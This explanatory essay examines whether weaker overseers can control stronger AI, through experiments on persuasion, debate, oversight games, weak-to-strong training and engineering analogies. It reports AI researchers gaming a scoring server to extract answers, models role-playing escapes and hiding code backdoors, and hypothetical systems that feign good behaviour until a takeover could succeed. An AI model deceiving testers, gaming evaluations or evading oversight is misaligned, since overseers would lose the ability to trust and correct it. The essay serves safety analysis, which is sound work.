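None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a professional fundraising firm increased it by 7 pence.

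The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited its speed and length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar finding from earlier research, that filling a message with facts mattered more than tailoring it to the listener.

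Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were true, which is the most worrying result for oversight. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were hardly more likely to think a persuader had lied when more of its claims were inaccurate. If a judge in a debate responds the same way, an honest debater's accuracy gives it no advantage over a liar who makes as many claims.

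This is limited evidence about oversight, because the participants were ordinary survey-takers, not trained overseers, and they had no opponent to point out errors. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a follow-up to the charity experiment found no lasting effect on donations. This fading matters less for oversight, though, because an overseer who is persuaded only briefly can still approve a dangerous action.

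The study also suggests a partial defence. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages removed its lead over the coached debaters, much as a word limit stopped the critic from exploiting the judge in the mathematics experiment. An overseer can impose these limits without having to win the argument, but they would also make it harder for an honest system to explain something complicated.

### Which questions leave a judge exposed

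A judge is safest when she can settle the dispute by checking something herself. She can run a program on the input that supposedly breaks it, multiply two factors, or find a quotation in the original document. Being persuasive helps a debater little here because the result doesn't depend on how anyone describes it.

She is easier to deceive when she can check any piece of evidence but not all of it, as when she must decide whether most studies support a drug. If the studies are heavily on one side, a random sample will probably reveal a lie, as long as she can judge the studies in it. A sample may miss the flaw if the studies are almost evenly divided, or if the case depends on a long chain of reasoning in which every step must be correct.

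An overseer is most vulnerable to a more capable debater on questions that depend on a judgement about values or the distant future. No measurement settles whether a country should adopt a policy, and nobody can yet observe whether giving an AI system more authority will turn out well in ten years. She can check some of the facts on each side, but she still has to weigh them, and the debater can influence how she does so. Decisions about AI oversight often include such questions. She could try to replace "Is this system safe?" with narrower questions, such as whether it can reach a particular file, but she would then have to decide for herself whether they cover everything that matters.

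### The five questions

1. **Who designed whom?** People design the rules and can set AI systems against each other, which no ape, infant or employer could do with minds of its own making. But both debaters are often copies of one model, so they may share a blind spot.
2. **Does the stronger party want to escape the limit?** The graph method works even if the prover wants nothing else. Debate works by giving each system a reason to expose the other, and it would fail if both preferred to deceive the judge.
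3. **Can the weaker party check results more cheaply than it could produce them?** Yes, and sometimes by an enormous factor, when the result comes with evidence she can test. She gets no such discount on a question of values.
4. **Can the weaker party survive a failure and correct it?** One wrong verdict among thousands in training may do little harm. A wrong verdict on whether to release a dangerous system could be permanent, and a guarantee that holds only on average offers little comfort there.
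5. **How large is the gap?** In the graph method it makes no difference. In debate, the two systems need to be well matched and the judge has to get the last small question right, and in experiments oversight succeeds less often as the overseen system gets stronger.

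## Experiments with weak overseers and stronger systems

Chess players use a formula to calculate how fast their chances of winning fall as their opponents get stronger. Researchers have begun to apply it to overseers and the AI systems they oversee. Other experiments pit weak players against superhuman programs, or have a small AI model teach a larger one.

### Ratings

Arpad Elo, a physicist, devised the rating system that most chess players use. If a player's rating is *D* points lower than the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

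1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A player who is 400 points weaker expects 1/11, or about 9%, and one who is 800 points weaker expects about 1%. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten, so the expected score becomes tiny but never reaches zero.

The formula works only to the extent that a single number can describe a player's skill. It implies that anyone who regularly beats the champion would also easily beat the players the champion easily beats. This is roughly true of human chess players, but Go has an exception.

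### Chess at odds

Vinding assumed, when comparing chess ratings, that both players start with the same pieces. Strong players have long helped weaker ones by removing one of their own pieces before the game, which is called giving odds.

In 2020 Komodo, then one of the strongest chess programs, played six fast games against the grandmaster David Smerdon, starting each without a knight. Smerdon won 5–1. Elo's formula predicts this score for a player about 280 points stronger than the opponent. If Komodo was 800 points stronger than Smerdon on equal terms, the missing knight was worth nearly 1,100 points to him. Six games are too few for a precise figure, but the missing knight clearly more than made up for the difference in skill.

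Smaller odds may not be enough. In 2016 Komodo gave Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, a different small advantage in each of four games, such as an extra pawn. Nakamura drew three of them and lost the other.

Programs can also learn to play well with fewer pieces. Developers have trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, for games in which it starts with fewer pieces than its opponent. In very fast online games, these versions have beaten grandmasters when starting without a knight and many amateurs when starting without a queen. The human players had less time to think than Smerdon did, so the results aren't directly comparable with his. But they suggest an overseer shouldn't assume a restriction will stay as effective as when she first tested it, especially if the system can practise under it.

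Nobody knows how much an overseer gains by keeping an AI system off the internet or reading its messages, whereas chess players know roughly what a knight is worth. Researchers could estimate the value of each measure by running the same contest with and without it.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

In 2022 KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program purely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, by getting it to leave a large ring of stones open to capture. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo searched about ten million positions per move.

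Human experts can use the same trick. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, had won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

The attacking program beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateur Go players. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats, and the wins form a circle. So a player with a much higher rating may still have a weakness that a lower-rated player can exploit.

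Later attempts to remove the weakness failed. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but after some further training the attacker won 92% of its games.
- Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence produced a version that rarely lost to any attack it had already met. A new attacker beat it 81% of the time after using less than 5% as much computing power as the defence, though it did worse when the defended program searched for longer.
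- A program built on a different type of neural network had the same weakness.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily explain to novices how to defend against it. The program had seen many examples but didn't learn a general defense.

These results are encouraging for an overseer looking for a weakness in a stronger system. But the attackers could practise for as long as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never changed. Developers can do this with an AI system before releasing it, but a system that keeps learning might work out how people had beaten it. The results are more worrying for an overseer who uses a very capable AI as a guard, because a much weaker system might find a way past it, and the guard's developers might be unable to fix the flaw even after seeing it exploited.

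### Oversight as a game

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) applied Elo's formula to contests between an overseer, called the Guard, and a system trying to defeat it, called the Houdini. They had language models play both roles against one another and gave each model a separate rating for each role. They then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

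They expected skill at any such game to follow a curve with three parts. A model too weak to understand the game gains nothing from being slightly more capable. Beyond some level of capability, its rating rises in a straight line as capability increases, until it plays perfectly and the rating levels off.

A counting game showed this pattern. Players take turns counting upwards by one, two, three or four, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who starts by saying 1 can always say 6, 11, 16 and 21, whatever the opponent does. A child who knew this and went first would beat a superintelligence. An overseer is in a good position whenever more skill stops helping beyond some level and she can reach that level.

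The four games designed to resemble real oversight have no such obvious ceiling. The last column of the table gives the overseer's estimated chance of success against a system rated 400 points higher in general ability, with help from intermediate overseers if that improves the result.

| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's rating as models improve | Opponent's rating as models improve | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
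|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to find the secret killer among them | Rises faster than the killer's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge tries to pick the debater who is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw that the other model has hidden in a program | Almost flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

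Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. By this estimate, a judge facing debaters 400 points more capable would do barely better than chance. In the other games, random play would almost never succeed.

The figure for Backdoor Code may be too pessimistic. The opponent succeeded only if the program still passed its ordinary tests, the hidden flaw worked and the overseer missed it. More capable models succeeded more often because they wrote more flaws that worked, though the overseer was no more likely to miss those flaws. The estimate assumes that this improvement continues, but it has to stop once a model can write a working flaw every time. However, the flaws were simple and often obvious to people, and a much more capable system might also learn to hide them better.

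Wargames provides the least evidence about real escapes. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the story and decided at the end whether the AI had escaped. In 12% of the games, it introduced the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate. The name seems to come from a character on a chatbot website. The outcomes may depend as much on the narrator model's tendencies as on the players' skill.

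All four estimates are extrapolations. The models' Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. To reach 400 points, Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines beyond the data and assumed that neither side would hit a ceiling. They also assumed that Arena ratings measure general ability, though they acknowledged that the ratings may partly reflect what people like to read. The researchers told the opponents to misbehave, and a system pursuing its own aims may behave differently.

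Even with these reservations, the estimated failure rates are far higher than regulators accept in other fields. Engels and colleagues note that the United States aims to limit damage to a nuclear reactor's core to less than once in 10,000 years of operation. In the best of their four games, the overseer would fail about half the time.

### Chains of overseers

If an AI is too capable for an overseer to supervise directly, she might work up to it in steps. She could use a trusted AI to oversee one that is slightly more capable, then trust that one to oversee the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The difference in capability is smaller at each step, but oversight has to succeed at every step.

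Suppose the total gap is *D* points and the chain has *n* equal steps. Suppose also that the task favours the overseer, so that she would have a lead of *a* points over an equally capable opponent, and that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

[1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *a*)/400))]ⁿ.

For a gap of 800 points, this gives the following chances.

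| Number of steps | Overseer has no lead | Lead of 400 points | Lead of 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

When the overseer has a lead of 400 points, success is almost four times as likely with four steps as with one. Eight steps are worse than four because there are more contests to lose. If the overseer has no lead, she is more likely to lose than to win at every step, so adding steps reduces her chances. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case.

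The best number of steps also depends on how quickly each side improves. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the overseer's rating rises faster than the opponent's, and the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, the opponent's rating rises faster, and two steps are best for a limited range of gaps, with a single step best beyond that range.

The formula treats each victory as producing an AI that can be trusted to oversee the next one, but winning a game is weak evidence of that. A model that finds a hidden flaw in another model's program shows that the program is unsafe, but doesn't make the other model trustworthy. The formula also treats the steps as independent. If an early overseer misses a flaw and its successors inherit the same blind spot, the errors could build up.

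People might also have to repeat the whole process for every new generation of AI, and each repetition would add to the total risk of a permanent failure.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

The overseers in these games judge what a stronger system has already done. An overseer might instead use her judgements to train the system, in the hope that it learns to do better than she can. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using small models in place of people. They had a small model answer a set of questions, then trained a much larger model on those answers, mistakes included. The larger model consistently outperformed the small one.

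That is surprising, because training rewarded the larger model for matching the small one's answers. Burns and colleagues suggest that the larger model already had most of the relevant knowledge, so it could use the small model's answers to identify the task and then do it with its own greater ability. Similarly, someone who speaks poor French could show a bilingual assistant that she wants a letter translated, even if her own attempt is full of mistakes.

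To measure the improvement, Burns and colleagues defined the *performance gap recovered* as

(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 75% after training on the teacher's answers. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap, which gives a value of 0.5. A value of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a value of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

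| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often more than half for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, and up to 40% or more when the gap was small | Using a chain of intermediate models |
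| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never more than 20% | Extra training on the replies without any ratings, which added 10 to 20 percentage points |

The results were worst for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task most relevant to oversight. Developers commonly train a model to make these predictions, then use them as rewards to train chatbots. If people's judgements stopped being reliable, one way the errors would enter training is through these rewards.

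The chess puzzles provide some direct evidence on chains, in which each model teaches a slightly larger one. A much larger model learned little when a small model taught it directly, but performance improved with a chain. Chains helped only a little with the language questions and not at all with predicting preferences.

### Imitating the teacher's mistakes

Suppose an overseer labels 1,000 plans as safe or dangerous and gets 100 of them wrong. An AI system that learns which plans really are safe will disagree with 100 of her labels, while one that learns to predict her labels could match all 1,000. Training rewards agreement with her labels, so it favours the second system. Testing both systems against her labels would also favour the second, even though it repeats her mistakes.

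The central worry about training a stronger system on a weaker overseer's judgments is that it might learn to repeat them. It might know that a plan is dangerous and still call it safe, because the overseer would have called it safe. It wouldn't need a hostile aim, since it would be doing what it was trained to do. The overseer would then get no help with the plans she misjudges, where she needs it most.

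Burns and colleagues found some of this imitation. Their students agreed with the teachers more often than the teachers were right, so the students must have copied some mistakes. When the gap in ability between teacher and student was large, students often improved at first, then got worse as training continued. Rewarding a student's confidence in its own answers reduced the copying on the language questions.

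Larger students copied fewer of their weak overseers' mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic, because the students had never learned to imitate small language models, whereas systems trained on vast amounts of human writing get plenty of practice at predicting people.

A student can't easily learn to reproduce an overseer's haphazard errors, because they follow no rule. But if the overseer always approves long, confident answers, the student can learn that rule quickly. People's mistakes often follow a pattern.

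Later work partly explains when the method succeeds. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend on how accurate the teacher is and whether its confidence matches how often it is right. The theory also supports stopping training before the student fits the teacher's answers too closely. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that developers should take into account whether the student already knows the answer. A wrong label can only do harm if the student would otherwise have answered correctly. But it is hard to find out what the student knows when the overseer doesn't know the answer.

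### AI systems as the researchers

By 2026 AI systems were doing this kind of research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher. Both models were small, the teacher with about half a billion parameters and the strong model with about four billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a task about chatbot replies. The copies of Claude recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

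The AI researchers could submit answers as often as they liked to a server that held the correct ones and returned a score, which an overseer of a superhuman system could not do. Some of the 97% may therefore reflect repeated attempts at the same test. Results on other tasks are a better indication of the methods' value. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Another successful method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

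Wen and colleagues also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's normal training system. The method improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied it badly, and the result doesn't show that the method can't work at that scale.

The AI researchers also cheated in ways that none of the human researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, they found that the most common answer was usually right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They extracted correct answers from the server by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The human researchers tried to block these tricks, but new ones appeared. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict.

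Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. This is a modest success for human oversight, but it depended on people understanding what the AI researchers had done. Wen and colleagues found the methods much quicker to check than to invent, but they think this may change as AI systems produce stranger ideas.

Anthropic extended the approach in a later report, in which Claude trained models by itself to do better on public tests for problems such as deception and flattery. A better score is useful only if the test measures the right thing, and the cheating in the earlier experiment shows why people would need to check that it does.

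### Beyond human level

The chess and Go programs are the only systems in these experiments that far exceed people at their task. But they can only make legal moves, so they can't persuade anyone to remove a handicap such as a missing knight. Smerdon's advantage would be less secure against a system that could talk to the person who had restricted it.

The language models could do more, but their overseers didn't face anything beyond human ability. In the teaching experiments, the larger models had probably been trained on human discussions of similar questions. Applying knowledge that no person has written down might be harder for an AI system. However, Burns and colleagues got an encouraging result when an older image-recognition program taught a stronger one that had no earlier training on labelled pictures. The student still did much better than its teacher.

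A bigger problem is that these students had no apparent reason to hide what they knew. A misaligned system might deliberately copy its overseer's mistakes, or answer honestly only when the overseer could check. The opponents in the oversight games tried to deceive only because they were instructed to, and they weren't far more capable than their overseers. None of these experiments tests a system that is both far more capable than people and trying to evade their oversight.

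Researchers could also measure success only because they had the correct answers. The ceiling is unknown for questions that no person can answer, so nobody can calculate the gap recovered. Burns and colleagues suggest a useful intermediate test, in which eight- or nine-year-old children would supervise the strongest available models. Adults would know the answers, and the children's mistakes would be human mistakes.

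The formulas and qualitative findings therefore carry over to future systems better than the percentages do. It seems safe to conclude that restrictions can offset a skill gap and that a chain of overseers needs an advantage at each step. There is much less reason to trust an estimate of 10% or 50% for those systems.

### The five questions

1. **Who designed whom?** People wrote the programs and chose how many pieces each side had. In the teaching experiments, the weak teacher shaped only the last stage of the student's training, after the student had acquired most of its abilities elsewhere.
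2. **Does the stronger party want to escape the limit?** A chess program tries to win despite the missing knight, but it doesn't try to get the knight back. The Houdinis tried to escape because someone had asked them to.
3. **Can the weaker party check results more cheaply than it could produce them?** The researchers could, because they had an answer key. An overseer without one might mistake a perfect copy of her own errors for success.
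4. **Can the weaker party survive a failure and correct it?** A chess player can set up the pieces and try again. In a chain of overseers, an undetected failure produces an untrustworthy overseer for every later step.
5. **How large is the gap?** An extra knight was enough to overcome an enormous gap in chess. The language models in the oversight games were at most 274 points apart, and the estimates for 400 points are already poor.

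## Aircraft engines, space probes and learning from tests

Researchers whose weak overseer loses a game can change the rules and play again. Engineers have made many dangerous machines safe in a similar way, by studying each failure and improving the next machine. Yann LeCun expects AI to become safe this way. In June 2023, according to BANG Showbiz's *'Godfather of AI' plays down fears*, he compared worries about human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets didn't exist yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable.

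### The turbojet argument

LeCun explained the argument more fully in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years at Meta. He said nobody would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people in it without a test flight, hoping it wouldn't blow up. He thinks it is just as unrealistic to imagine developers switching on an untested superintelligence. He added that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. By this reasoning, a long list of ways an AI might escape is weak evidence that engineers can't control it, because a critic in 1930 could have written an equally long list of ways a jet engine might fail.

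The argument requires gradual progress, but it doesn't require AI to stay less capable than people. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every field. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) records his prediction that AI will reach the level of a rat or a cat before that of a person, which will leave time to make it safe. He conceded that designing the guardrails is "not a solved problem". Even so, he said an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to people as your next jetliner is to blow up. According to Park's *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards. His figure for AI is a forecast that engineers will match the safety record jetliners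 have established over decades of flights.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make a related argument that relies more on institutions. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and people adopting those products. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, they say, adoption lags decades behind invention because organisations and regulators slow it down. They also expect that a system will have to work reliably in minor tasks before anyone lets it make important decisions, so its faults should show up while they can do little harm. *AI as Normal Technology* calls the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and recommends making society resilient instead of planning for superintelligence.

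Slow adoption gives little protection against a system that causes harm before anyone adopts it. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested.

### How flying became safe

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT have calculated how the risk of dying on a commercial flight changed worldwide.

| Period | Passenger boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
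| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk roughly halved every decade. Boaz Barak (2025) gives similar figures in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He puts the current rate at one fatal accident in about 16 million flights, and says deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold.

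Much of this improvement came from investigating crashes. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in May 1952. In early 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 56 people on board. Their cabins failed after about 1,290 and 900 flights, although de Havilland had pressurised a test section more than 16,000 times before it cracked. The company had earlier overloaded this section in another test, which happened to strengthen the metal where cracks would otherwise have started. Investigators found the cause by recovering wreckage from the sea and repeatedly pressurising a whole Comet in a water tank. Manufacturers around the world then changed how they designed and tested cabins.

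Other accidents led to changes in how people work. At Tenerife in 1977, a captain began his take-off in fog without clearance and hit another airliner on the runway, killing 583 people. Afterwards, aviation authorities standardised the wording of radio messages, and airlines trained crews to challenge a captain who seemed to be making a mistake.

In a note added to LeCun's interview, TIME's editors wrote that this trial and error killed thousands of passengers. In 1972 alone, airliner accidents killed more than 2,000 people. But each crash destroyed only one or two aircraft. Regulators could ground the rest, and engineers could study the wreckage. The flaw in the Comet's cabin was also the same whether or not anyone was looking for it.

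In a 2025 interview with LeCun, Nicholas Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world, while AI has little regulation. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs testing and official approval, and that chatbots need less because they carry little risk of major harm. This answer is fair for a program that reads X-rays, but less convincing for agents that write and run software for many purposes, since a regulator can't test every use in advance. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that LeCun blames the July 2026 break-in on badly designed closed environments and calls such incidents entirely preventable. He may well be right, but most air crashes were preventable too, and engineers often learned how to prevent them only after they had happened.

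### Safeguards that must work the first time

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers won't be able to use this kind of trial and error for the most important safeguards. Developers can test and correct an AI system while it is too weak to overpower them. Once it is strong enough, the safeguards have to work without having been tested under that condition. Hinton made the same point in October 2026, saying that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance", according to Common Dreams.

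Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task with three kinds of engineering in which testing is difficult, including building space probes. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars before a spacecraft gets there, as Steven Adler explains in his review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than 100 million dollars, disappeared during its descent in December 1999. Investigators concluded that its software had probably mistaken the jolt of the legs unfolding for the landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up.

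That failure is also a reason for some optimism, because a proper test on Earth would probably have revealed the fault. Engineers had tested the legs on the ground, but with wrongly wired sensors, and they didn't repeat the test after fixing the wiring. First attempts can also succeed, as NASA's first attempt to land on Mars did with Viking 1 in 1976. All six of its attempts since 1999 have succeeded too, partly because it learned from losing the Polar Lander. But rocket engineers can calculate most of the forces a probe will meet, while AI developers have no comparable equations for how a new system will behave.

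Nuclear reactors show how a process can suddenly become too fast for people to control. A reactor's power is steady when each splitting atom causes, on average, exactly one more to split. In uranium fuel, under 1% of the neutrons that cause these splits are released late, typically by several seconds. Operators have time to adjust the reaction as long as it needs these late neutrons to grow. If it can grow without them, the power may multiply many times within a second.

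At Chernobyl in 1986, operators running a safety test pressed the emergency shutdown button. The control rods had graphite tips, which briefly strengthened the reaction as the rods went in, and the reactor exploded within seconds. So a shutdown mechanism can fail, or even make things worse, just when people need it.

The AI parallel is a system that helps improve its successors, which then improve theirs even faster. Nobody knows whether this process has a threshold like the reactor's. Physicists know where the reactor's threshold is and can design reactors in which the reaction slows as they get hotter, but AI developers would have to discover any such threshold by approaching it.

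In computer security, engineers also face an opponent. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in widely used encryption software for about two years. The software let one computer send another a short message and ask for it back, stating the message's length. If the request overstated the length, the reply could include other data from the second computer's memory, such as passwords. Ordinary requests gave the correct length, so billions of them could pass without revealing the flaw, but an attacker could exploit it with a single request that overstated the length.

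Aircraft also have to withstand rare events such as bird strikes, but birds don't target an engine's weak points. Of the three comparisons, security is the most relevant to a misaligned AI, because such a system might search for the cases that testers had missed. It is much less relevant to an AI that makes mistakes unintentionally, and for those mistakes LeCun's comparison with turbojets is reasonable.

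### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how a good safety record could mislead people. He imagined a period in which AI-controlled vehicles and drones cause accidents through poor judgement. Smarter versions cause fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Developers then test a far more capable system in a closed environment, where it behaves well, and release it. But a misaligned system would also behave well in the test if it understood that it would otherwise be shut down or altered. Bostrom used the term *treacherous turn* for the change in such a system's behaviour once it is strong enough to succeed.

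The turn can happen without any change in what the system wants. Suppose a misaligned system values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 10 and a failed takeover at zero. It does better by cooperating as long as its chance of success is below 10%. If that chance is 0.1%, 1% and 8% in three successive generations, all three cooperate. A fourth generation with the same aims and a 20% chance would attempt a takeover.

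Bostrom added that a turn doesn't require deception. A weak system that aims to please its owner may find that being helpful works best. A stronger version might discover that it can please her by interfering directly with her brain, an option the weaker version never had and so wasn't hiding.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the general difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes". In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he separates safe situations, in which developers can observe an AI's behaviour and correct it, from dangerous ones, in which bad behaviour could mean permanent loss of control. Developers have to use the safe situations to make the AI behave well in the dangerous ones. Carlsmith notes that people can sometimes make this kind of inference. For example, he is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, even though the friend has never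 had one.

The inference is harder with AI because developers may misjudge what the system is doing even in safe situations, and it may be trying to mislead them. Fewer tests are also safe as systems become more capable. A very persuasive system might be dangerous to talk to, and one that is very good at hacking might be dangerous to run on an ordinary computer network. Success in one dangerous situation is useful evidence, but Carlsmith says each new kind of dangerous situation is another attempt that has to succeed.

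In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that even AIs with strange motives might reject chances to seize power, though he thinks relying on this is extremely dangerous. He points out that developers can study an AI's behaviour much more thoroughly than anyone could study a person's, because they can repeat tests at computer speed and vary one detail at a time.

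### What a thousand clean tests prove

Suppose a system passes 1,000 independent tests. If it fails each test with probability *p*, the chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least one test more than 95% of the time, so developers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. But a rate of 0.3% would still produce about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

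| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with them, at 95% confidence | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | About 0.03% | About 300 |
| 3 million | About 0.0001% | About 1 |

Showing that an AI matches aviation's rate of one fatal accident in 16 million flights would take about 48 million tests without a failure. Running that many may be possible for short tasks that a computer can mark automatically. It is much harder for tasks that last months or whose results only an expert can judge.

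These limits are the highest failure rates compatible with the results, and the true rate may be far lower. But someone who initially considered every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should, after 1,000 clean tests, see only about a 50% chance that the next 1,000 uses will also be free of failures.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Suppose one use in 10,000 gives a system a real opportunity to escape, and the system takes half of those opportunities. It would escape about 50 times in a million uses. If no test includes such an opportunity, the system could pass a billion tests and still escape at that rate in real use. De Havilland made a similar mistake, with less at stake, when it tested a cabin section stronger than the cabins its passengers flew in.

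Testers can give an AI system fake opportunities to escape. If the system ignores 1,000 of them, it probably takes fewer than 0.3% of opportunities like those. This estimate applies to real opportunities only if the system can't tell them from fake ones, which evaluation awareness makes doubtful.

### The gradualist answer

Gradualists answer that developers need not jump from harmless systems to one that could overpower everybody. Capability rises in steps, they argue, and developers can test each generation in slightly more demanding situations than the last. Paul Christiano objected in 2022 that Yudkowsky tended to conflate two claims. Christiano agreed that people have to succeed at the first critical attempt, but not that they can learn nothing from earlier failures.

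The Moon landing, which Carlsmith mentions as a success on the first dangerous attempt, shows how much an organisation can rehearse. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back. Two months later, the crew of Apollo 11 had to do only the last part of the mission for the first time.

Aviation regulators also extended permission in steps. American rules used to keep most twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. From 1985, approved aircraft could fly two hours away if their engines failed in flight no more than about once in 20,000 hours. From 1988, they could fly three hours away if their engines failed no more than about once in 50,000 hours. AI developers could likewise make each increase in a system's access depend on its record. That record would be less informative if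 the system was waiting for more access before it misbehaved.

Gradualists expect at least some misaligned systems to misbehave too early. Suppose 1,000 copies of a system each have a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that they could escape. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that none of them tries is about one in 23,000, so developers would almost certainly get a warning. But if all the copies reason alike and make the same decision, the chance that none tries is 99%.

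Alarms make a warning more likely. Barak argues that detection matters more than prevention, because someone who wants a dangerous answer from an AI needs to get past its refusals only once but must avoid detection on every query. By the same reasoning, an overseer watching for misbehaviour by the AI itself has an advantage, if she recognises it and can still stop the system.

Earlier AI systems can also help to check later ones, though such chains of overseers have weaknesses. Barak adds that the harm a misaligned system can do depends on its power relative to others. He says North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons, but today other countries are strong enough to contain it. He accepts that a superintelligence with no equal would succeed if it set out to destroy humanity, but he thinks people could survive a misaligned one if there were many superintelligences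 and most were aligned. This is a good argument against treating any one level of intelligence as fatal, but it fails if the defending systems have the same flaw as the misaligned one.

### Small steps and the time between them

As with chains of overseers, smaller steps reduce the total risk only if each step is safe enough to offset the number of steps. Ten steps that each carry a 5% risk of permanent failure are together about as dangerous as one large jump with a 40% risk.

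Some skills have improved in large steps. *The Problem* (2024), from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, says that within about a year Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Chess programs took decades to make similar progress, so Go may be unusual, but developers can't be sure beforehand which skills will improve quickly. A small improvement can also matter a great deal if it is the last thing a system needs to escape. People could therefore lose control suddenly even if progress is gradual, just as a reactor can respond suddenly when its power is raised slowly.

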